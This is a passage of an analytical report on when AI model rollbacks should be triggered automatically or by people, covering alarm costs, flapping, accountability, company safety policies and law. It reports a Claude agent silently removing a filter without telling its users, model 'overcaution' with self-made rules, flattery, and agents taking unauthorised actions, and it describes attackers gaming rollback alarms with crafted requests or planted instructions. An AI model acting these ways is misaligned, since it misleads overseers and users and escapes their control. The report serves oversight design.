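Abbas and colleagues propose treating such harms as budgets instead of costs. The operator sets a maximum probability for each kind of severe harm, and compares costs only among options that stay within it. For an alarm, the budget limits how long a suspect version may keep running. Suppose p is 0.3, a bad version causes the severe event once in 1,000 hours, and the operator accepts a 1-in-1,000 chance of it per alarm. Waiting t hours adds a risk of 0.3 × t/1,000, so a person has about 3 hours and 20 minutes to decide before the machine should act. With a budget, the operator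 doesn't have to put a price on someone's health, but still has to estimate how often the event happens.

The operator also has a stake in the decision, because it bears most of the burden of a needless rollback, in lost features and engineers' time, while users bear most of the harm from a regression. If h counts only refunds and legal claims, the rule will favour waiting too often. Abbas and colleagues argue that operators should count harm to everyone affected, publish the values they use with reasons, and apply each budget separately to every affected group, because an average can hide a much higher risk for some people. It would also help to recalculate the break-even with h ten times higher and ten times lower. If either change alters the decision, the operator should not present it as a result of the arithmetic.

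### Alarms that users provoke

The base-rate calculation assumes that false alarms happen by chance, but a determined user can cause them. The user might prefer an older version or find it easier to misuse. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests an hour and refuses 2% of them, and a rollback starts when refusals reach 4%. About 210 extra requests in an hour that the model is sure to refuse would trigger it. If the alarm covers only a canary that receives 5% of traffic, and the attacker has an account in it, 11 would be enough.

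Ordinary customers can have a similar effect unintentionally. Li and colleagues note that one customer creating many virtual machines on weekdays can increase the number of failures, which then falls at the weekend. Comparing the old and new versions on the same traffic removes most of this effect, but works less well against an attacker who has found requests that only the new version refuses. If the new version contains a safety repair, the attacker can easily find such requests by trying what the repair was meant to block.

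Limiting how much any one account can contribute to an alarm makes an attack harder, though an attacker can open more accounts. A better protection is to confirm the alarm on fixed test questions, which users cannot influence, before an automatic rollback begins. Some real faults, such as the caching bug in Claude Code, will not show up on those questions, so any alarm the questions do not confirm should go to a person. If the automatic trigger also skips versions marked unfit for return, an attacker cannot use it to bring back a known safety flaw.

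### Five alarms

The table applies the rule to five alarms, using illustrative values. In this example, a person takes 2 hours to respond and dismisses 10% of true alarms and 80% of false ones. A regression lasts 72 hours if its alarm is dismissed.

| Alarm | p | h | R | Break-even p | Who holds the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted output | 0.9 | 10 | 20 | 0.15 | Machine reverses and reports |
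| Jump in refusals | 0.3 | 10 | 100 | 0.47 | Machine halts the rollout, person decides on reversal |
| More flattery | 0.3 | 5 to 100 | 60 | 0.52 to 0.05 | Machine reverses unless a person vetoes |
| Small fall in coding quality | 0.3 | 2 | 60 | 0.73 | Machine recommends, person decides |
| Unauthorised actions by an agent | 0.3 | 500 | 60 | 0.01 | Machine reverses and reports |

Rollback is easiest to automate when the alarm is for corrupted output. If the new version puts stray Thai words into English answers and the old one does not, an engineer's judgment is unlikely to improve the decision. A person might still be better at limiting how much is rolled back. The faulty configuration that corrupted Claude's output in 2025 affected Anthropic's own service, but Anthropic found no corruption on the other companies' platforms that offer Claude. Rolling back everything would have disrupted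 healthy services. The operator can limit such disruption by automatically rolling back only the servers where the alarm went off and asking an engineer to check the rest.

A jump in refusals is harder to interpret, because the operator may have intended it. *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately limited its Fable 5 model on some tasks, including AI research, in June 2026 and later said it had made the wrong tradeoff. In November, users again accused Claude of sabotaging their work. This time Anthropic blamed "overcaution", in which the model becomes too attached to rules it has made for itself during a long task. Someone at the company can determine whether refusals come from a policy or a fault, which an alarm cannot do. The June limits also weakened answers without telling the user, so an alarm might not have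 detected them.

Rolling back could also remove a protection that the operator wants to keep. Fable 5's biology filters blocked many harmless questions, and Anthropic repaired the filters instead of withdrawing them. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic优化Claude Fable 5模型生物安全机制，减少85%误拦截* (2026) reports that the repair sent 85% fewer biology questions to a lesser model in Anthropic's tests, while limits on specialised biology and drug development stayed in place. A halt does not carry this risk. If a needless halt counts as a loss of 5 units, its break-even is only 0.04, so a machine can order it alone.

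There is a good case for automatic rollback when a release has nothing to do with safety policy. If a routine change to the serving code makes the model refuse harmless test questions, the refusals are almost certainly a fault, and customers whose work has stopped should not have to wait for a person to step in. Operators could require engineers to state before each release how much it should change refusals, and automatically roll back any release that goes well beyond that.

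For flattery, the break-even ranges from 0.52 to 0.05 depending on how heavily the harm is weighted, so the rule is inconclusive. A veto arrangement suits this uncertainty, and its window can be taken from the budget for severe harm (a little over three hours in the earlier example). It also guards against wrong dismissals, which seem especially likely when users rate a flattering version highly, as they did with GPT-4o. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good. Requiring a written reason for a veto would apply the same principle after launch.

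Until an operator has tested its AI judge on past releases and knows how often it is wrong, a flattery alarm should probably only recommend a rollback and leave the decision to a person. Tone is difficult for a machine to judge. An AI judge may mistake warmth for flattery, and many subscribers valued GPT-4o for its warmth. A full rollback also discards everything else in the release, which in GPT-4o's case included attempts to improve memory and provide fresher information.

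A small fall in coding quality does harm slowly, and the evidence for it takes a long time to collect. If detection takes 19 hours, as in the earlier illustration, waiting another two hours for a person to decide lengthens the delay by only about a tenth. The developer may also have accepted the drop in exchange for something else, as when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort to shorten waits.

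That example also supports the opposite choice, because people then took 34 days to reverse the change. The word-limit prompt supports automation even more strongly. Removing one line causes little disruption, and with R at 5 the break-even falls from 0.73 to 0.18, below the alarm's p of 0.3. Automatic reversal therefore makes sense for prompt lines and settings, except where the operator has recorded in advance that it accepts a stated loss of quality. A person should still decide whether to roll back new weights. Anthropic now plans bake periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might reduce intelligence, which would also let an automatic system halt such a change before it reaches everyone.

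An agent that takes unauthorised actions can do irreversible harm within minutes, so an automatic system should act first and report to a person afterwards. Abbas and colleagues assign irreversible actions a very low failure budget and recommend separating the model that writes a request from the system that authorises it. The authorising system can then suspend the agent's tools as soon as it detects a violation, before any rollback is complete. It needs its own record of what the agent did, because the agent may not report everything it does. Pearl describes a complaint from the head of a dating company, who said a Claude agent had agreed to add a filter on race, then removed it without reporting the removal. The company would have seen an open refusal, but a silent removal is discovered only if someone compares the agent's work with its instructions.

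The main argument against full automation is that a single violation is weak evidence about a version. The user's permissions may have been unclear, or an attacker may have planted instructions in a document to provoke a rollback. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also do damage, such as leaving a database half converted. For these reasons, the automated system should respond to a single violation by immediately suspending only the agent concerned. It should return all traffic to the old version only when violations appear across several unrelated accounts and are more frequent than under the old version.

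## Preventing repeated switching between versions

The cost rule for automatic rollback is applied to each alarm separately, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the withdrawn version is redeployed and triggers the alarm again. Each rollback may be reasonable by itself, but a service that keeps switching between versions can perform worse than one that stays on either version.

### How flapping starts

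The simplest cause of repeated switching is a noisy measure close to its threshold. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026), a study of robots whose skills change over time, tested a rule that restores the previous version when performance falls more than 15% below the median of the last three readings. As an illustration, if readings varied around a steady average with a standard deviation of 10%, the rule would trigger a rollback on about one reading in ten even though nothing was wrong. With a standard deviation of 5%, it would do so on about one in 200. The next reading will usually look normal, which may persuade someone that the withdrawn version is safe to reinstall. Frequent checks make this worse because each one can produce a false alarm.

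If the release system always installs the latest approved version, it will also undo a rollback, because it treats the restored version as out of date. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent a similar loop that can occur in systems that retrain their models automatically. Corrupted input looks like a change in the world, so the system trains a new model on it. The system withdraws that model when it fails its trial, but then trains another because the input is still corrupted.

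Frequent rollbacks can do harm even when the data is sound. On one stream of forestry data, Sadeghian and colleagues added a trial stage and rollback to a system that retrained whenever it detected change. The modified system rolled back 57 times per run and, after allowing for costs, made about 18,600 fewer correct predictions than the original, because many of the models it rejected would have been improvements.

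If the alarm compares today's results with last month's, a change in users' requests can make each version look bad in turn. Running the versions side by side avoids this, but the test can still pass a bad version if the other is worse. Sadeghian and colleagues therefore also require a new model to beat a fixed minimum. If both versions of an AI service fall below such a minimum, the alarm should alert a person, since switching is unlikely to help.

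Slow measurements can also cause repeated switching. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) warns that a long delay in reacting can turn correction into sustained oscillation. Suppose an alarm uses the average score over the past 24 hours. An hour after a rollback, 23 of those hours still come from the withdrawn version, so its poor scores may trigger the alarm against the restored version. The operator can prevent this by starting a new average after every switch.

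### What each switch costs

When the model changes in the middle of a conversation, users may notice a different manner, and the quality of the answers can change too. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model write all but the last reply in a conversation and another write the last. They compared these conversations with ones that the second model had written alone. Across nine models, the switch changed success at following instructions by between −8 and +13 percentage points, and question-answering scores by about 4 points in either direction. Of the 144 combinations they tested, 34 showed a statistically significant change, compared with about seven expected by chance.

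The second model sometimes treated earlier answers as settled instead of rereading the source text. Some of the largest gains came when a weaker model continued a conversation that a stronger one had started. Switching between models in the GPT-5 family barely affected question answering but changed instruction-following scores by up to 11 points, so switches between versions from one developer are not necessarily smooth. Khraishi and colleagues recommend replaying old conversations through the replacement model before a switch. An operator could do this in both directions before a release.

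Each switch also wastes computation, because each version needs its own cache. Switching back soon may not help, since other requests can push saved calculations out of memory before they are reused, according to *Serving a Revisable World* (2026). For illustration, if 10,000 open conversations each contain 20,000 tokens, a switch could force the service to reprocess 200 million tokens.

Agent tasks are hard to restart. According to *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), recovery may involve restoring a snapshot of the agent's memory or making new transactions to offset earlier ones, and some actions cannot be reversed at all. Repeatedly switching versions means repeating this recovery work. Restoring a snapshot also erases anything users have saved since the operator took it. Operators can avoid most of these interruptions by letting each session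 finish on the version that started it, but they then need enough capacity to run both versions.

Repeated switching also makes the original fault harder to find. After three switches in a day, that day's scores and complaints come from both versions, and someone who complains in the afternoon may be describing an answer the other version gave that morning. Khraishi and colleagues advise logging which model wrote each turn. Sadeghian and colleagues exclude trial periods from the data they use to judge the established model, because two models were answering then.

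### Separate thresholds, waiting times, caps and locks

An operator can set a stricter standard for returning to a version than for staying on it. For example, it might withdraw a version when its score on a 100-point test falls below 85 and restore it only when it scores above 88. The gap between the two thresholds has to be larger than the random variation in scores, so three points would be too few for a test like Kaplan's, in which two runs of the same model typically differed by about that much. But too wide a gap can keep a better version out of service.

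Separate thresholds are harder to use for rollback than for other decisions. *Taming the Chaos* (2025) describes a system for serving language models that uses them, along with waiting periods, to decide when to add and remove servers. That system can still measure demand after either decision. A withdrawn model version has no users, so it has no live score to compare with the return threshold. The operator has to send it copies of current requests or run it on fixed test questions, which may not reveal the fault that caused the rollback.

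A minimum time between switches is simple, but it can prevent the system from responding to a new fault. Sadeghian and colleagues compared two ways of blocking retraining after a rollback. One always waited for 5,000 records, while the other could stop waiting once 200 records in a row showed no corruption. Their test data had 2,266 corrupted records, then 500 clean ones, then a real change that called for retraining. In all 30 runs, the fixed wait was still in force when the change began, while the flexible wait had ended 146 records before the change. Accuracy was 62.5% with the fixed wait and 67.0% with the flexible one.

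This shows that a fixed wait can fail, but not how often. Sadeghian and colleagues designed the stream after their planned test had found no benefit, and if the change had come 200 records earlier, both systems would have been blocked. The models were also simple classifiers. Still, when the operator knows what caused a rollback, it makes sense to base the length of the wait on that cause. Sadeghian and colleagues also allow retraining during some waits if accuracy falls far enough, and an AI service needs a similar exception for severe harm.

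A cap limits the number of automatic switches. GitHub (2016) allows its system for replacing failed database servers to act once on a given group of servers, then blocks further automatic action on that group for about 30 minutes or until a person clears the block. Half an hour would be too short for AI models, since it would still permit 48 switches a day. An operator could instead allow one automatic rollback per release. The weakness of any cap is that a false alarm can use up the allowance, so that a person has to respond to a later, real regression.

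A lock lets a machine withdraw a version but requires a person to reinstate it. This is the most direct protection against flapping, because the machine cannot complete the cycle. The release system must also refuse that exact version until someone clears the lock. A lock does not stop a machine from withdrawing one version after another, so it should be combined with a cap on automatic rollbacks. It also makes false alarms more harmful, because a good version stays out of service until someone reviews the evidence. If a needless rollback on Friday evening lasts until Monday, the operator should count the loss over that whole period as R, the loss from a needless rollback, when deciding whether the alarm may trigger a rollback without human approval.

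### Suspending an agent until it passes new tests

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, July 2026) proposed a stricter lock for AI agents at financial institutions. Whenever an agent's underlying model changes, the institution suspends the agent at once, even if nothing seems wrong. It discards the record of normal reasoning that it used to detect drift, and reinstates the agent only after new tests and a new record. This rule allows no exceptions for the two riskiest of the three classes of agent. The institution also suspends an agent if its system prompt is changed without approval.

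For the riskiest agents, the tests include attempts to hijack the agent with malicious instructions. They also include at least 500 samples of the agent's reasoning, and people must approve at least a tenth of these. The institution checks hourly for a new underlying model for these agents, but only weekly for the least risky ones, which could therefore run on an untested model for days. The check relies on the supplier reporting new versions, so it would miss unannounced changes.

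Drift without a known model change gets a milder response. If an agent's reasoning drifts past a threshold, a person reviews it while the agent keeps working. The institution suspends the agent if the drift reaches one and a half times the threshold or the review takes too long. This avoids suspending an agent every time a reading narrowly exceeds the threshold.

The proposal would stop an agent from switching back and forth between untested models, but it would cause an outage. If all of an institution's agents use the same model, one update by the supplier would suspend them all. A rollback also changes the underlying model, so the rule, read literally, would suspend the agents again when the old model returned. Operators could avoid this second suspension by keeping the old model's test results and reasoning record, and accepting them if the prompt, tools and settings still match. They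 could also test a new model before moving any agents to it, provided the supplier still serves the old one.

Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their framework only in a simulation of 17 agents, using artificial data instead of a language model's reasoning. The simulation covered drift and the spread of failures between agents but not a change of underlying model, so it is unknown how long these suspensions would last or how many faults they would catch.

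### The penalty method from internet routing

Internet engineers faced a similar problem in the early 1990s. Networks exchange information about which addresses they can reach, and an unstable connection can make a route disappear and return repeatedly. Every router that uses the route must process each change, and the extra work can make routers fail, which causes more changes. *BGP Route Flap Damping* (RFC 2439; Villamizar, Chandra and Govindan, 1998) describes a remedy that allows occasional changes but suppresses a route that keeps changing.

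Each time a route disappears, the router adds a fixed penalty to the route's score. The score then decays by half over a set period, the half-life. If it rises above an upper threshold, the router stops using the route, and it starts again only when the score has fallen below a lower one. With no new penalties, a score of P₀ falls after t hours to:

**P(t) = P₀ × 2^(−t/H)**

Here H is the half-life in hours. RFC 2439 gives only sample settings. *Making Route Flap Damping Usable* (RFC 7196; Pelsser, Bush and colleagues, 2014) lists the best-known values, which are the defaults on Cisco's routers: a penalty of 1,000, suppression above 2,000, release below 750 and a half-life of 15 minutes. Juniper's routers suppress a route at 3,000 and also add a penalty when it returns.

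An AI service changes version far less often than a route changes, so this example keeps Cisco's penalty and thresholds but uses a half-life of 24 hours. Each automatic switch, in either direction, adds 1,000 to the penalty.

| Hours since first switch | Switch | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | New version to old | 0 | 1,000 |
| 12 | Old version to new | 707 | 1,707 |
| 24 | New version to old | 1,207 | 2,207 |

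The third switch takes the score above 2,000, so automatic switching stops. The score then takes 24 × log₂(2,207/750), or about 37 hours, to fall to 750. If each version can provide 200 scored answers an hour, the operator will have about 7,500 from each by then, nearly twice the 3,800 needed in the earlier example to detect a fall in the success rate from 70% to 67%. The withdrawn version would have to answer copies of requests to provide its 7,500.

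These settings would miss slower switching. If the service switched exactly once every 24 hours, the score would approach 2,000 but never exceed it, so the switching could continue indefinitely. Villamizar and colleagues give a similar example and advise a half-life considerably longer than the interval between flaps. With a half-life of 72 hours, the third daily switch would raise the score to about 2,424 and stop automatic switching for about five days.

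Routing engineers later found the early defaults too aggressive. When a route fails, routers may try several alternatives before they settle, so a single failure can look like flapping. Well-connected sites suffered most because they had more alternatives. *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations on Route Flap Damping* (Bush, Pelsser and colleagues, 2013) recounts that in 2006 the working group, which advises network operators, recommended turning the method off because it did more harm than good.

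The group recommended the method again in 2013, with a suppression threshold of at least 6,000. RFC 7196 repeated that advice in 2014, suggested 12,000 for cautious operators and called the 2,000 threshold too aggressive. In a week of measurements, raising the threshold from 2,000 to 6,000 reduced suppressed routes by 90%. The method still cut routing updates by 19%, compared with 47% at the lower threshold, because a few very unstable routes caused many of the updates. But RFC 7196 told manufacturers to keep their defaults, to avoid disrupting networks that relied on them.

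Operators of AI models should not simply copy the higher thresholds, because in the 12-hour example the score would level off at about 3,400 and never reach 6,000. The more useful lesson is to count causes instead of messages. If one bad release sets off alarms in five regions and each region rolls back, the operator should add one penalty, not five. Pelsser and colleagues also suggest a test mode that calculates penalties without suppressing anything. An operator could run it on past releases before relying on the method.

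### Which version serves while switching is suspended

Before each release, the operator should decide which version will serve if automatic switching stops. This should usually be the earlier version, if it is fit to return to, because it has a longer record of stable service. In the worked example, the earlier version is already serving after the third switch. If automatic switching stops while the new version is serving, the system should make one last switch to the chosen version. Villamizar and colleagues similarly advise suppressing the use of an unstable route but not suppressing its removal, and being more lenient when there is no alternative route.

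The person responsible for the service should record this choice with the release, and the engineer on call should be able to change it during an incident. If the operator has marked the earlier version unfit to return to, the new version should serve unless it is doing enough harm to justify a shutdown.

Routers restore a suppressed route automatically once its penalty has decayed. For an AI model, the automatic trigger should be able to act again after the 37 hours, but a person should still decide whether to reinstate the withdrawn version. Villamizar and colleagues say network operators should clear a penalty by hand when they have credible assurance that the problem has been fixed. Similarly, an engineer who has found and repaired a model's fault should be able to end the wait early, provided they record the cause and the tests that the repaired version passed.

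A suspension should block only switches between versions. If an agent starts making unauthorised payments during those 37 hours, the automatic system must still be able to cut off the agent's access to its tools.

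## Assigning responsibility: company policy, law and records

Some rollback decisions will turn out badly, however an operator divides them between people and machines. An automatic rule may withdraw a good version and break customers' software overnight, or a regression may last for weeks because nobody ordered a rollback. Someone then has to explain what happened, repair the damage and change the process that allowed it.

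### Who answers for a machine's rollback

One view is that only a person should make a decision, because only a person can answer for it. A 1979 IBM training slide stated that a computer must never make a management decision because it can't be held accountable. Punishing a machine achieves nothing, and an AI system's stated reasons may not match what drove its choice. People may also take more care over a decision if they know they will have to explain it.

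An automatic rollback is a human decision made in advance. Someone chose the signal, set the threshold and approved the rule, knowing that it would sometimes be wrong. That person had weeks to test the rule on old data, so they can usually explain their decision better than an engineer who had 25 minutes to make one in the middle of the night. Regulators also hold companies responsible for automated actions. The SEC fined Knight Capital $12 million for weak controls, although software sent the orders.

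This reply is strongest for a fixed rule, because its owner can estimate its errors in advance. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody can fairly be held responsible for a learning machine whose behaviour they could neither predict nor control. An AI agent that chooses which change to reverse fits that description better than a rule that triggers rollback at a set error rate. But an operator can limit the agent's choices and test it on past incidents. An operator who does neither is responsible for giving the agent that power.

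Responsibility for a trigger is hard to assign because many people contribute to it. One engineer writes the alarm, another builds the AI judge, and a committee approves both and does not review them again. Each threshold should therefore have one named owner. The owner needs the power to change the threshold or switch it off, or they could be blamed for something they cannot control. The approval should lapse unless someone renews it, perhaps every year.

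The view that only people should order rollbacks is weakest when nobody acts. There may then be no decision for a reviewer to examine, even if users have had worse service for weeks. If a default applies after a time limit, there is a recorded outcome whether or not anyone acts. On balance, the reply to the human-only view is more convincing, as long as the owner is held responsible for missed alarms as well as false ones.

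### When the nearest person takes the blame

Requiring human approval can also put responsibility on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure often falls on a human operator who had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

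One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which early accounts blamed largely on the operators. A relief valve had stuck open, but the operators were relying on a control panel light that suggested it was shut. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close the valve.

Blame can be divided between a company and its operator, as when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its computer was driving. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking in that mode and had not designed its own system to alert the safety driver to an emergency. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, while the driver, who had been looking at a phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was at fault, but Uber had made safety depend on hours of unbroken attention, and Bainbridge had warned in 1983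 that people cannot sustain it.

Suppose a company gives an engineer five minutes to confirm a rollback, with a machine's recommendation but no comparison between the versions. If the engineer approves a needless rollback, the record will show a human decision, even though the company had made a good decision nearly impossible. A reviewer should ask whether the engineer had enough time, evidence and authority to choose differently.

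The table lists suggestions for who should answer first in common cases, by explaining the decision and correcting its cause. This is compatible with reviews that do not punish reasonable mistakes. The company is still accountable to its users in every case.

| What happened | Who should answer first |
|---|---|
| An automatic rule withdrew a good version | The threshold's owner and whoever approved automatic action |
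| A software fault set off the alarm | The team that maintains the alarm |
| An engineer approved a false alarm or vetoed a true one | The engineer, if the evidence summary made the mistake clear; otherwise whoever designed the summary |
| An alarm sounded and nobody responded | The manager who arranged the on-call cover and chose the default |
| No alarm covered the fault | Whoever approved the release and its monitoring plan |
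| No earlier version was fit to restore | Whoever approved the release without one |

### What four companies say about deployed models

Most leading AI companies publish a policy on how they handle the most serious risks from their models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve of them. Four of these companies have published the following policies:

- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025)
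- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026)
- Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025)
- xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025)

The table gives the provision in each that comes closest to a rollback.

| Company and version | Closest provision for a model already deployed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | Review the safeguards if there is reasonable evidence that they are not working; urgent review of a sudden severe risk | The chief executive or a delegate, with advice from a Safety Advisory Group; the board may reverse the decision |
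| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Strongly consider pausing deployment to improve safety | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Update the safety case and safeguards after release | Corporate governance bodies |
| xAI, August 2025 | Possible temporary shutdown if running the system would materially raise the chance of a catastrophe | No named decision-maker for a shutdown, but an owner for each main risk |

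xAI is the most explicit about turning off a running system, though it says only that it "may" do so. None of the four policies sets out a procedure for returning to an earlier version when a new one behaves worse. OpenAI mentions rollback once, in a list of security controls for changes to its systems and infrastructure.

The policies also leave open what an engineer may do before senior people respond. OpenAI's advisory group cannot delay a decision, because the chief executive can act without it. In an emergency, the group's chair contacts the company's leaders directly. This could be quick during working hours, but the framework does not specify whether the on-call engineer may withdraw a model overnight before reaching them. The company may have settled this in internal rules, but outsiders cannot judge them.

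Anthropic made a much clearer commitment in an earlier version of its policy, version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025. If a model turned out to need stronger safeguards than the company could provide at once, Anthropic would first try interim measures, such as blocking some answers or using a less capable model for one subject. If those were not enough, it promised to "de-deploy the model" and replace it with one below the danger threshold. It also promised to write and rehearse procedures for restricting access in a safety emergency.

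Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, still listed as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026), omits the promises to replace the model and to hold rehearsals. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the first version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

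That is a serious argument against a long one-sided halt to development, but a weaker one against withdrawing one faulty model for a few days while customers keep using older ones, and it gives no reason to stop rehearsing. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI also lowered the priority of safety drills in favour of continuous testing by people who try to break its safeguards. Such testing can find weaknesses, but it does not give staff practice in withdrawing a model.

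These policies would not cover most regressions. OpenAI's framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that flatters people or writes worse code falls far below that, even if it affects hundreds of millions of users.

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document with a lower threshold, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new laws. The framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. It also describes an internal incident plan with a broader scope. Reports can come from automatic monitoring, staff, users, regulators or the press, and response teams investigate and contain the problem. The public description does not mention a rollback or who can order one, and it gives no time limit.

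When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risks, it records its reasoning and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. An operator could use such conditions as triggers by giving each one an alarm and an owner before the release. Whoever responds to an alarm would then know that the people who approved the model had already agreed that the condition was grounds for reconsidering their decision.

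### Promises made after regressions, and models held back

The promises that companies made after their own regressions are closer to everyday rollback decisions. In May 2025, after the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and to let concerns about personality, reliability or deception block a launch. It planned to let volunteers test some updates early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had said little about the April update because it expected the effect to be small.

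Announcements help with detection because users can connect what they see with the date of a change. Announcements also give customers a record to check against. But OpenAI did not say who could order a rollback after a launch or how quickly that person should decide.

Anthropic made more specific promises in April 2026, after the Claude Code regressions. It said it would run a broad set of tests on every affected model when it changed Claude Code's system prompt, and keep measuring the effect of each line. It had already built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit. It also promised that more of its staff would use the same public build as customers, and that staff would apply model-specific instructions only to the model they were written for.

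An audit trail for prompts provides much of what a rollback record needs, since it shows who changed which line and when. The staff change addresses one reason the caching bug lasted so long. But Anthropic, like OpenAI, focused on preventing and detecting bad changes. It set no limit on how long it would discuss a known loss of quality, which had been the main problem with the reasoning-effort setting.

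Companies have also begun to hold back finished models. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after testing an upcoming model called Astra, it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its framework. In late September, OpenAI decided not to release a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision.

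On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

People made both decisions before release, which is the best time to decide slowly. No customer depends on an unreleased model, so a week of argument delays its benefits but leaves nobody with a faulty service. The two decisions are therefore poor evidence that people should also control rollback after release, when every hour of discussion can add to the harm.

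### Planned withdrawals, from proposal to practice

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2023) was an early proposal for planning withdrawals. Because tests before release would sometimes miss problems, it argued, developers should prepare a range of responses, as cybersecurity teams do. A developer could block particular users, limit how often people use a model, remove a capability, forbid certain uses or shut the model down. The proposal applies only to models that the developer hosts, because nobody can reliably withdraw weights that people have downloaded.

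"Deployment Corrections: An Incident Response Framework for Frontier AI Models" recommends that developers keep control of access to their models, set up teams with incident plans, and have customers accept in advance that a model may be restricted or withdrawn. It also recommends that companies and regulators agree on a common approach.

OpenAI has an incident plan and response teams, and it warns customers that it may give less notice before retiring a model when safety requires it. Anthropic adopted a form of planned replacement and later removed it from its policy. There is still no shared standard for how bad a deployed model must be before its developer withdraws it, or for how fast the withdrawal should happen.

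In June 2026 a US government directive forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The export control directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June and barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using them, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, while its other models stayed available. A source familiar with the company said Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

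The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said the demonstration it reviewed revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The order came three days after launch, and Anthropic called it disproportionate (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

Whether or not the order was justified, it shows why developers need a way to disable a model for some users without disabling it for all. The directive covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic said it had to disable the models for everyone. A developer that already knew which customers could lawfully use a model might have kept it running for some of them, although checking every user's nationality would be intrusive and slow to set up. Because a government can also trigger a shutdown, an operator's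 plan should name the person who receives such an order and checks its scope.

### What the law requires

No law or official guidance described here requires or forbids an automatic trigger for rollback. The rules mostly cover whether people can intervene, how quickly a company corrects a fault and what it reports. Many apply only to certain uses or to very severe harm.

The EU's AI Act sets the most detailed duties, for "high-risk" systems such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, override their output and stop them safely. Under the article, overseers should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. An automatic rollback seems compatible with Article 14 as long as people can still override it. Requiring an engineer to confirm each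 rollback would be harder to defend as effective oversight if the engineer always confirms.

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think a high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform the companies that use it. Providers that have already tested a rollback are better placed to act immediately. Returning to a version that has passed its official assessment may also be simpler than a hurried repair, which could count as a substantial modification and need a new assessment.

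Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents within 15 days of becoming aware of them, or within 10 days for a death and 2 days for the most disruptive cases, such as serious damage to critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An operator can comply and still stop the harm by returning traffic to the old version and keeping the new one, its settings and its logs unchanged.

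These duties do not yet apply. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses such as hiring and credit, and the later one covers AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, the high-risk rules would usually not cover an ordinary chatbot or programming assistant.

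The EU AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models already apply. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Those that sign its safety chapter agree to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary if its systemic risks (risks of large-scale harm) become unacceptable. They also agree to assign responsibility for managing those risks and to report serious incidents within deadlines of 2 to 15 days. The Act also lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

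OpenAI names its Irish company as the provider responsible in the EU and a different company as responsible for compliance in California. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk. A regulator can learn from this which company to contact, but not who can order a rollback. Someone at the Irish company might have to wait for engineers employed elsewhere to act.

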